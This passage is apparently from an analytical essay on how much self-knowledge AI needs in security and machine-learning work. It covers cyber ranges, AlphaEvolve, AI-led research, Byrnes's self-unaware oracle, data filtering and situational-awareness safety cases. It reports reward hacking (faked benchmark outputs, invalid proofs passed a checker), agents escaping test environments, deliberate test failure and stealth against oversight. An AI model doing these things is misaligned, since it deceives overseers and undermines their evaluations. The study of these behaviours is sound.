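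Finding this flaw takes logic and almost no knowledge of computers, because Alice and Bob could be people exchanging padlocked boxes. Moving old programs to a language that prevents memory errors, as Sumner did with Bun, also removes many security holes, and the translation was mostly step 2 work. For this part of the field, Carlsmith was probably right to doubt that patching security holes requires situational awareness.

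### Working inside a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained security tasks and on *ranges*, which are simulated company networks. For the self-contained tasks, AISI estimates the longest task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's limit was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and two later models exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so these tasks can no longer measure its limit.

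The ranges test whether a model can get through a whole network once it has access to part of it. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. Both networks are small and nobody defends them, so the results don't show how the models would do against a company with working alarms and security staff.

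An agent investigating a network from inside has to know which machine and account it is working from, because its commands run on one of the machines it is investigating and the account limits what they can do. Reading source code doesn't require this knowledge. The searching agent similarly had to know that the tally described its own searches. The network agent's work therefore involves step 3 because of where it works as well as what it studies.

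This is harder on real networks, which record everyone's activity together. Suppose a company hires a tester to look for weaknesses the same week a real intruder gets in. The tester has to know which of the recorded changes are its own, so that it can undo them afterwards and spare the security staff from investigating them. This requires a very small amount of self-locating knowledge. An AI tester could get by with its account name and a list of its past commands, without knowing that it is an AI.

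AISI plans to add active defences to its tests. It could then run the same network with and without giving the agent a clear record of its own actions, and compare the results to measure how much that knowledge matters. The separation between an agent's task and its surroundings can also fail. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside the test.

Security work reaches step 4 when the systems it protects are AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Designing such a system requires predicting what language models will try to do and why, so an AI that did this job would need detailed knowledge of systems like itself. This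 part of security will probably grow as companies use more agents.

### Machine learning without a self-model

A very simple program can do some machine-learning engineering without a model of AI. Before training a network, somebody has to choose how many layers it will have, how large each should be, and how much to adjust the network after each batch of examples. Developers have long used automated search to make some of these choices.

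An evolutionary search might keep a collection of 100 network designs, each with a score from a short training run. It picks 25 at random, copies the best of them with one small change, trains the copy and adds it to the collection. Then it removes the oldest design and repeats the process. In 2018 a team at Google used this kind of search to produce AmoebaNet, an image classifier that beat the best hand-designed networks of the time.

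The search program only handles a list of settings and scores. It has no information about what a layer does, and it could search for a better bread recipe in the same way if somebody baked and scored the loaves. Its work is at step 1. People supplied the knowledge of neural networks when they decided which parts the program could combine, how long to train each design and what to score. The search therefore shows that a program can contribute to machine-learning engineering without a self-model, but it isn't an acceptable method for the whole job.

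Training a specialised network takes more knowledge than the search program contains, but little of it is about systems that talk or use tools. A language model that trained a weather network would have to understand error measures, memory limits and probably transformers, since some weather networks are transformers too. But it wouldn't have to understand prompts, human ratings, or how a model behaves when it recognises a test, because none of these apply to a weather network. This work is at the lower edge of step 4 because the two systems share a design but have very different training and uses.

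### One method for geometry and for Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies one method to problems that vary widely in how closely they relate to the system itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary search over programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the new versions. The successful ones are added to the collection of programs the model can rewrite. The language model makes informed guesses where older evolutionary searches made random changes.

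Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. The system needs step 2 knowledge because its method is to write programs that describe the arrangements. The problem itself doesn't require that knowledge, since a mathematician could look for arrangements by hand.

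Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini, the family of language models it relies on, by 23 per cent. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, which implies that the calculation had taken only about a twentieth of the training time.

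For AlphaEvolve, the Gemini job was much like the others. It received a program for multiplying large matrices, rewrote it and got back its running time. Knowledge of processors and memory presumably helped, so D for this task may be well above zero. But the program would have run no faster if the language model had known that its own successor would use it. The data-centre rule may likewise assign some of AlphaEvolve's own computations, but it works equally well whether or not the system can tell which ones they are.

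By 2026 customers and other Google teams had used AlphaEvolve to improve neural networks quite unlike a language model. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it helped a network for planning electricity grids find workable solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. It also made networks that predict the forces between atoms about four times faster to train and use. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers with it. The same source quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). The system didn't need to think of the chips as its body to improve the circuit, though Dean's phrase describes the effect of the work well.

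All these results come from the developer or its customers, and they cover only problems that are scored automatically. Automatic scoring affects whether an AI needs to model itself, because a good evaluator replaces much of the understanding the AI would otherwise need. When nobody can write an evaluator, the AI has to judge for itself whether a change to an AI system is an improvement.

### Faster code and better-behaved models

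Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much the original code could be improved and doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up. So the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how much faster they make AI development.

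This test mostly requires knowledge of processors, memory and the order of calculations, so it is nearer to step 3 than step 4. The same is true of much everyday work on large language models. When a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. The fault could have occurred in any large computing system, not just one used to train AI.

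*Post-training* is harder to separate from an AI's knowledge of itself. It is the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, including RLHF, and it determines much of how the model answers questions and follows instructions. The work involves choosing examples of good behaviour, guessing which unwanted habits those examples will also encourage, and testing the model for weaknesses that an average score would miss. If a language model does this work, nearly all the knowledge it needs is about models like itself.

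AI systems already do some of this work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to post-train a smaller model and saving its researchers several weeks. The paper adds that Sol's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this.

Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a research question about models supervising other models: how well can a weaker model train a stronger one? The measure was the share of a gap that the method closes:

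> share of gap closed = (score with weak supervision − weak model's own score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak model's own score)

For example, suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model scores 80 when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 when the weak one supervises it, the method has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 75 per cent. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rule. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

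This is step 4 work, since the agents had to reason about how one language model learns from another's mistakes. They could have written every hypothesis in the third person, as the human researchers presumably did.

### How much AI research does AI do?

If AI already did most AI research, the highest step of the scale would describe a large and growing kind of work. Developers have an unusual incentive to automate this research, because better AI can speed up the next round. But the published figures mostly measure how independently AI works rather than how much its tasks refer to AI.

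Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic worked out these figures from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

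An agent counts equally towards the 26 per cent whether it leads the clean-up of a badly organised code base, which might be step 2 work, or a study of how language models learn, which is step 4. So the index doesn't measure how much knowledge of AI the work required. Epoch AI has also proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, and rating each task on both scales would come much closer to measuring this.

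OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses that list to show what the company's researchers ask agents to do, dividing the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use of agents grew in every category from January to August, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The largest category in January was writing research and infrastructure code. OpenAI's teams also reported fewer requests for technical help, because agents are good at finding faults in research infrastructure. Much of this work is the same kind as other software engineering.

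In the same document, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much as one that solves the problem. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

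Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The new index at least relies on records of work instead of opinions.

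Kirgis and colleagues ran one of the few independent tests. They gave the main questions of two unpublished research papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every error they encountered. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after tests that were too small, and had responded to criticism by adding qualifications.

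One question was about the personas of language models, the kind of system the agent itself is. The other was about detecting when a network that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent did slightly better on the personas question, where we might expect it to do worse if a lack of self-knowledge had been the main obstacle. Two papers are far too few to settle this, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

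The agents did fail at managing their time and money, which depends on knowing about oneself. They could check how much of each remained at any time, yet both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents learned from human writing what people can do in a few hours, and didn't recognise that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

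These models readily identify themselves as AI systems. But if the explanation is right, they didn't use that knowledge when planning their work, and planned as if they worked at human speed. The same mistake would spoil a six-day project on medieval trade, so the problem comes from the work setting rather than from machine learning as a subject. A manager could reduce it by telling the agent how many revisions it can make in an hour.

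### From knowing about language models to knowing that one is a language model

The last step, designing a successor, seems the most likely to require an AI to think about itself, because it has to decide what is wrong with present systems, including itself, and what to change. Anthropic has tested a small part of this skill. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for a model released five months earlier. But in 127 cases where the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

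None of these choices requires the model to think "this is about me". Yet it would be strange if a system that understood language models in such detail never noticed that it was one. The case for expecting it to notice is that the inference is short. Suppose a model starts out with no idea whether a person or a language model is doing its job, and gives the two equal odds. It then observes that everything reaches it as text, that its instructions measure its budget in tokens, and that it has just written 1,000 lines of code in a minute. If each observation is ten times as likely for a language model as for a person (an invented figure), the odds become:

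> 1 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1

The real odds would be lower because the observations overlap, but they would still be high. A worker that can trace a crash to one debugging option among thousands of jobs should be able to draw this conclusion. It can recognise more clues if it knows more about language models.

Berglund and colleagues give a different reason to expect a model to learn which system it is. As models grow, they represent the world in more detail, including earlier models, the companies that built them and the hardware they run on. A representation that also includes which of these systems the model itself is would be more accurate, so a model might acquire it even if it didn't help to predict the next word. The weak point in this argument is that training on text rewards accurate predictions, so an accurate belief about itself that never changes a prediction gets no reward.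 Berglund and colleagues are unsure whether the main training on text or the post-training that follows will matter more for learning this.

Facts about a kind of thing never logically imply that one belongs to that kind. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated this in 1979 with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. The example assumes that they can't work this out from anything they know, whereas an AI working as an engineer has plenty of clues about what it is. It is therefore logically possible for an AI to be an expert on language models without knowing that it is a language model, but a capable reasoner with those clues would find it hard to remain unaware of this once it considered the question.

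A model might never consider it, though. Perry found out that he was the messy shopper only because he was looking for that shopper. An engineer repairing a training run is looking for the cause of a crash and may not ask who is doing the repair. Berglund and colleagues judged in 2023 that models at the level of GPT-3 didn't know in the full sense that they were language models, or knew it only weakly, although they had read about language models. Those models may have lacked the ability to work it out rather than the occasion, and newer models are far better at reasoning.

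Commercial chat models mostly don't have to infer what they are from token budgets, because their developers train them to say what they are. Whether a model would infer this without that training matters mainly to someone who wants to train an AI to do engineering and deliberately avoid teaching it what it is.

Even if a capable worker will nearly always find out what it is, the work may not require it to. The removal test can separate the two by taking away only the self-locating part:

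> D_self(T) = best score on task T with full knowledge − best score with the same knowledge of AI and computing, but without knowing that any of it applies to oneself

D_self can't be essential to training language models, because human engineers train them without it. Engineers know things about themselves, such as how tired they are and which mistakes they tend to make, but those are not facts about AI. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini also suggests that D_self isn't essential, because its evaluator would measure the same running time for a program no matter who wrote it.

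D_self might be above zero for a few tasks, such as predicting how a change in training would affect a model. A language model could predict its own response to the new examples and use that as evidence, which a human engineer can't do. This would be useful if models had good access to their own workings. But Song and colleagues found that models predict other systems' settings as well as their own, which suggests that, so far, this method would add little.

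Judging models is another case. When Claude marks the work of other copies of Claude, it may favour answers written in its own style. A marker that knew this could correct for it, but the person who set up the comparison can also account for it by using a different model as the marker. Similarly, an agent that maintains the computers it runs on needs a list of machines to leave alone, so that it doesn't switch itself off in the middle of a repair, but it doesn't need to be told why those machines are on the list.

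### Which field ranks higher?

The ratings below are judgements, like those for the other fields. The last column shows what a worker would have to know about itself, rather than about systems of its kind.

| Field | Task | Step | Route | What the worker must know about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Verifying a protocol | 0–2 | Subject | Nothing |
| Security | Finding flaws in source code | 2 | Subject | Nothing |
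| Security | Working inside a live network | 3 | Subject, workplace, feedback | Its account, its machine, its past actions |
| Security | Protecting AI agents | 4 | Subject | Nothing, unless it is one of them |
| Machine learning | Searching over designs with a given score | 1 | Workplace | Nothing |
| Machine learning | Speeding up training code | 3 | Subject | Nothing |
| Machine learning | Training a weather network | 3–4 | Subject | Nothing |
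| Machine learning | Post-training and testing language models | 4 | Subject, feedback | Little; perhaps its own biases as a judge |
| Machine learning | Planning a successor | 4 | Subject | Little; perhaps how it would respond to a change |

Machine-learning engineering requires more knowledge of AI than cybersecurity does, at least when the product is a language model. Its workers need to know in detail how such models are built, whatever tools they use. Automated search and good evaluators can take over parts of the job, but someone still has to decide what the search may change and what counts as an improvement.

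Cybersecurity requires more self-modeling than machine-learning engineering, judging by where the AI works. A language model can design a training run from a written description and let other software carry it out, whereas an agent inside a live network has to keep track of where it is and what it has done. A person could take over some of this work by running the commands and reporting back, as with faults on a live system, but an intruder can keep acting while the AI waits for the report.

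Machine-learning engineering therefore still ranks above cybersecurity, as the definitions suggest, but the two fields overlap a great deal. A company that only trains weather networks needs less knowledge of systems like a language model than one that protects thousands of AI agents. Live security work is probably the field that most often requires a worker to know facts about itself, although those facts are mostly account names and lists of commands.

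## Is work that needs no self-knowledge done by systems that have none?

Checking a bakery's recipes for allergens requires no knowledge of AI. A bakery that automates the job will still probably use a general-purpose model trained on thousands of papers about neural networks, because nobody sells a model limited to knowledge of ingredients and allergens.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith gives reasons why people might end up building systems that plan and have *strategic awareness*, meaning that they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power in it would do for them. One is that building such a system may be the most efficient way to automate a task with the techniques available, even if the task doesn't require it. Another is that strategic awareness may be hard to prevent once a system is sophisticated enough.

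The first answer is about cost. Suppose a specialised model costs £1 million for each job, while a general-purpose model costs £5 million to build and £100,000 to adapt to each job (these figures are invented). For n jobs, in millions of pounds:

> specialised models = 1 × n
>
> general-purpose model = 5 + 0.1 × n

Three jobs cost £3 million with specialised models and £5.3 million with the general one. For ten jobs, the specialised models cost £10 million and the general one costs £6 million. Most customers never have to pay the whole £5 million, because the developer has already spent it and recovers it from everyone who uses the model. On cost alone, the general model should therefore be the better choice for nearly every job it can do well. A specialised model can still be worth choosing if it does the job much better.

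### Specialised and general systems, field by field

The table compares the systems that do the central work in each field.

| Field | What does the central work | Does that system have knowledge of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Specialised networks | No |
| Protein and materials design | Specialised networks, sometimes run by general-purpose agents | The networks no, the agents yes |
| Pure mathematics | General-purpose models, after an earlier period of specialised provers | Yes |
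| Software engineering and cybersecurity | General-purpose models | Yes |
| Machine-learning engineering | General-purpose models working with people | Yes |

Mathematics fits Carlsmith's argument best. In 2024 AlphaProof, which only proved theorems in Lean, was among the strongest systems, but general-purpose models have since produced the best-known results. Weather forecasting hasn't made the same shift to general-purpose models.

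The likely reason is the form of the data. Mathematicians write their results in words and symbols, so a model that reads most of what people have published also learns mathematics. Wind at 13 heights every 25 kilometres is recorded as grids of numbers rather than prose, so a forecasting model has to learn from the grids themselves, and reading the rest of the internet doesn't help much. If this is right, how much self-knowledge a field requires is a poor predictor of how much its AI systems will have, and whether people keep the field's knowledge in text matters more.

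Five rows are weak evidence for a theory. Developers have presumably also spent far more on general models than on specialised provers, and that difference alone might explain the change in mathematics.

### When the general system builds the specialised one

A general-purpose model can also work with non-text data by writing a program that trains a specialised model on it. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on scientific problems where they can do this. Its 90 tasks are based on papers selected from about 5,500 in Nature-family journals. In each task, the agent receives a scientific problem and the data, but not the paper's method. It has four hours, no web search and, in nearly every task, one graphics processor. It can submit answers repeatedly and sees its score each time.

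The benchmark compares each agent with the published result:

> g = (agent's score − published score) ÷ size of the published score

If the published score is 0.80 and the agent gets 0.84, g is 0.05. The sign is reversed for metrics where a lower score is better. An agent matches the published result if g is at least 0 and clearly beats it if g is above 0.1.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve agents. It matched the published result in 47.8 per cent of tasks and clearly beat it in 17.8 per cent. For ten of the agents, *NatureBench* also compares fields:

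| Field | Tasks | Match rate, middle of ten agents | Match rate, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Genes and molecules in cells | 31 | 35.5% | 54.8% |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 46.2% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 45.5% |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 21.4% |

The top figure represents three tasks out of five, so it is only weak evidence. In molecular design, Claude Opus 4.7 clearly beat the published result in two of the eleven tasks, and no other agent did so in any.

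The agents' methods matter more here than their scores. Most often, they turned the scientific question into an ordinary prediction problem and trained a model on the examples. This approach accounted for 45.5 per cent of the successful runs, and tuning, engineering and larger models accounted for most of the rest. Only 8.3 per cent succeeded through an alternative method based on reasoning about the science.

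In one good run, Claude Opus 4.7 beat the published result by 18 per cent on a task that involved finding cancer genes in eight biological networks. It trained several neural networks suited to data about connections and averaged their predictions. GPT-5.5 submitted 258 answers to a set of DNA problems but finished 14 per cent below the published result. It trained small models from scratch, whereas the published method started from a model already trained on a large amount of DNA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained a transformer to predict the products of chemical reactions and raised its accuracy from 14 to 59 per cent, largely by changing how the trained model searched for answers. The published figure was 91 per cent.

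Predicting what two chemicals will form is a step 0 task, since no computer appears in the problem. Training a transformer to predict it is step 3 or 4, like training a weather network. An agent that does this adds machine learning to the problem and has to judge how much training will fit into four hours. A poor choice of method caused 45.1 per cent of the failures, lack of time or computing power caused 24.4 per cent, and misunderstanding the task caused only about 3 per cent. GPT-5.5 also had 13 submissions disqualified for shortcuts such as making up output or exploiting the score feedback.

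The resulting network has no knowledge of computers, and a company could use it for years without calling the agent again. The network would then do the daily work without self-knowledge, while the agent, which has a good deal of it, would do the building and any repairs.

These results give Carlsmith's argument some support. Claude Opus 4.7's model time cost an average of $21.65 per task (not counting the graphics processor), which is very little compared with a researcher's salary. But it fell short of the specialists in more than half the tasks. The agents are now several releases old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

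The benchmark can't measure how much of protein biology an agent could do, because it includes only papers whose main contribution was a machine-learning method and leaves out laboratory experiments and pure theory. The agents it tested were therefore bound to be doing machine learning.

### Byrnes's self-unaware oracle

Even if general-purpose models are going to do most of the work, a developer might try to stem their self-knowledge by keeping them from identifying themselves among the things they know about. Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposes a way to do this for an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would learn by predicting missing pieces of a vast amount of text and video, and would build a model of the world in which nothing is specially labeled as "me" or "my actions". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news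 that an AI project was using that supercomputer, but it wouldn't conclude that it was the project. It would be like Lewis's two gods, who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is.

People could not ask such a system for advice directly, because it has no concept of being asked. Byrnes would have an ordinary program search the world model for the most likely scenario in which somebody finds a cure for cancer within ten years. People would then read the scenario and try the treatment. Once the oracle was famous, the most likely scenario might be that scientists consult the oracle in Mexico. He therefore suggested searching for a scenario in which a group with no access to AI oracles finds the cure.

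In the discussion under the post, Byrnes explained why he thought this would be safe. Every program does something inside its own computation, such as sorting a list, and something in the physical world, such as switching transistors. A chess program plans ahead, but only through chess positions. It doesn't plan to cut the power to its opponent's computer, because chess positions don't include computers. Dangerous planning involves events in the world, such as what a reader will do after seeing a certain answer. Byrnes argued that this takes both a model of the world and knowledge of how one's own computation is connected to it, and that his oracle would have only the model.

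One commenter accepted that such an oracle would probably be safe but replied that "we have no idea how to do this". A system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world, so training might produce that knowledge whether or not anyone wanted it. Byrnes conceded part of this. One of his examples was an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, which searches all possible programs for the one that best predicts the data. He agreed that the program it finds might have a concept of itself, even though the search does not.

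Byrnes hoped that engineers could label some variables as facts about the world and others as facts about the system, then prove that the two never mix. That would be a strong guarantee in a conventional program. In a large neural network, developers don't decide what each number represents and mostly can't tell afterwards, so they have no ready-made variables to label.

Other commenters doubted that ignorance would be enough. Evolution has no self-knowledge, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. A program whose only goal is to fill memory with zeros might find a security flaw by chance and start filling other programs' memory too. Byrnes answered that trial and error finds such tricks slowly and one at a time, which makes them much easier to contain than a plan. The DeepSeek prover that got invalid proofs past Lean looks like an example of this, since it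 produced only a few false proofs and people could repair the checker.

The objection to Byrnes's proposal that has held up best is that agents are more useful than oracles, so somebody would soon build an agent from any good world model. One of his examples was a future successor to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2's successors now write software and run experiments, and their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which Byrnes considered incompatible with his design. He also noted that a self-unaware system would begin to model itself as soon as anyone made it an agent. His proposal therefore doesn't describe the general-purpose models that companies sell, though it remains a possible design for a different kind of AI.

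### Taking the knowledge out

Data filtering is less ambitious than Byrnes's oracle, but it is the closest thing to a real removal test because it produces two models that differ mainly in their training data.

*Deep Ignorance* trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, with and without text related to biological threats. In the strictest version of the filter, a program removed every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, or 8.42 per cent of the main training data. A less strict version used a small language model to keep some harmless documents that the program had flagged in the data for the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

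On one set of questions about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no clear loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one.

But the filtered models did well on questions they couldn't otherwise answer when they were given a passage that contained the answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to remain ignorant of AI. Agents regularly read manuals, error messages and web pages, and one page about language models might supply much of what the filter removed. A weather network can't learn about AI this way, since it has no input for text.

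*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which removed medicine, gives a better idea of which other abilities suffer. Rathi and Radford picked out individual medical words and phrases and either ignored them in training or replaced them with a blank marker. With the blanks, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, did so badly on medical text that a model trained on everything could have matched it with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

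The filtered models did slightly worse at biology and about as well in other sciences and the humanities. When the filter removed more text, the losses grew and spread to every subject. If the same pattern holds for AI, removing text about AI should lower performance most in neighbouring subjects such as statistics and software, and little in geology or law. Rathi and Radford only suggest that their results extend to text about AI safety and testing. They also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

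Even when a filter is thorough, a model may still be able to detect that something is missing from its training data. A simple classifier could tell from the filtered models' internal activity whether a word was medical, almost as accurately as it could from an ordinary model's. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an ordinary model did, apparently because they could distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a model that had never read about AI might detect that a prompt full of references to tokens and prompts was unlike its training data.

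A comment on Byrnes's post gives another reason for caution. The commenter had worked for an advertising company that removed enough personal details from its customer data to meet the legal standard. The company later found it could still narrow any customer's identity to about three people on average. Facts about a model's origins may be just as easy to reconstruct from the data that remains.

Tice and colleagues trained models without discussion of AI, and Levine and colleagues trained models on old text. Both come closer to removing self-reference itself. But Tice and colleagues mainly studied whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes models behave badly, and neither team set out to measure how much worse a model becomes at designing proteins or proving theorems. A useful experiment would train models on data about everything except AI and computing, then score them on work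 from each field.

Program code could be the most damaging thing to remove from training data. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Including it raised scores on tests of reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and of general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. These are relative gains, so a model that scored 50 on a reasoning test without code would have scored about 54 with it.

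Those tests weren't about computers, so code presumably helped by giving the model practice in following exact steps. Formal proofs or logic puzzles might provide the same practice without teaching the model about computers, but unless somebody shows that they do, a developer has good reason to train any general-purpose model on code. The model will then learn about computers even if its customers only want help with contracts. This is a version of Carlsmith's argument in which the knowledge comes with the training that makes the model good at reasoning.

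### What a failed test shows

Even if developers can't keep self-knowledge out of a model, they can try to measure how much it has. The Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024), was an early large attempt, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some test whether a model can recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour, tell a test from real use, or follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All 16 models in the original study did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

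Chat models did better on SAD than the *base models* they were made from, which had only learned to predict text, but they did no better on tests of general knowledge. So a good part of what SAD measures came from post-training. This matters for the choice between general systems, because a developer who left that part out might lose little of the model's knowledge of the world, though the model would be harder to use.

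Later tests resemble real work more closely. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and agent records from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group would do so about 92 per cent of the time.

Google DeepMind went further and used such tests to argue that a model was safe. Phuong and colleagues (2025) built eleven tests of whether a model can reason about itself and its deployment to get something done, and five tests of *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of a very skilled human. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so they concluded that it couldn't cause severe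 harm by scheming.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clarity but question several steps. They find that the sources DeepMind cites show that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but not that a "basic" level is the minimum needed for severe harm. Without a known minimum, it is hard to say how badly a model must do on the tests before anyone can rely on the result.

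The reviewers also asked how strongly a failed test supports the claim that a model lacks an ability. The answer depends on how often a model that has the ability would fail anyway. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model lacks the ability. Let a be the chance that it fails if it lacks the ability, and b the chance that it fails if it has it. After a failure:

> probability that it lacks the ability = a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p))

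Suppose p is 50 per cent and a is 95 per cent (invented figures). A failure then raises the probability to about 90 per cent if a capable model would fail 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 61 per cent if a capable model would fail 60 per cent of the time.

The value of b might be high because the testers worded the task badly, allowed too little time or gave the model poor tools. A model that recognises the test could also fail on purpose. This problem is peculiar to situational awareness, because the models most able to fail on purpose are the ones the test is meant to detect. Nobody knows b well. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence in this way and found the exercise instructive, but they didn't get directly useful results from it.

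A model can also pass a test without having the knowledge it is meant to measure. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on its four-option test of biological knowledge, where guessing would score 25. The paper dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A test of self-knowledge needs the same precaution, because a model can often guess what an AI is supposed to say about itself.

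Test results also go out of date. The reviewers point out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so developers are working to increase the ability that the safety argument says is missing. They recommend that such arguments state in advance what behaviour would invalidate them.

Anyone with access to the training data of a specialised weather or protein network can confirm that it consists of temperatures or atom positions, and the network has no input through which someone could tell it about computers. This is much stronger evidence of ignorance than a chatbot's low score on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD).

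It still isn't evidence that the network is harmless. The reviewers' counterexamples to DeepMind's argument include Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed faulty software in 2012. The software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. It had no knowledge of itself and needed only its ordinary access to the stock market to cause the loss.

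## Where is AI used and paid for today?

People mostly use general-purpose models for writing, explanations and advice, which are outside the six fields. Programming is the biggest use within the six. Estimates of its share range from about 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the product and on what the researchers counted.

### What people ask for

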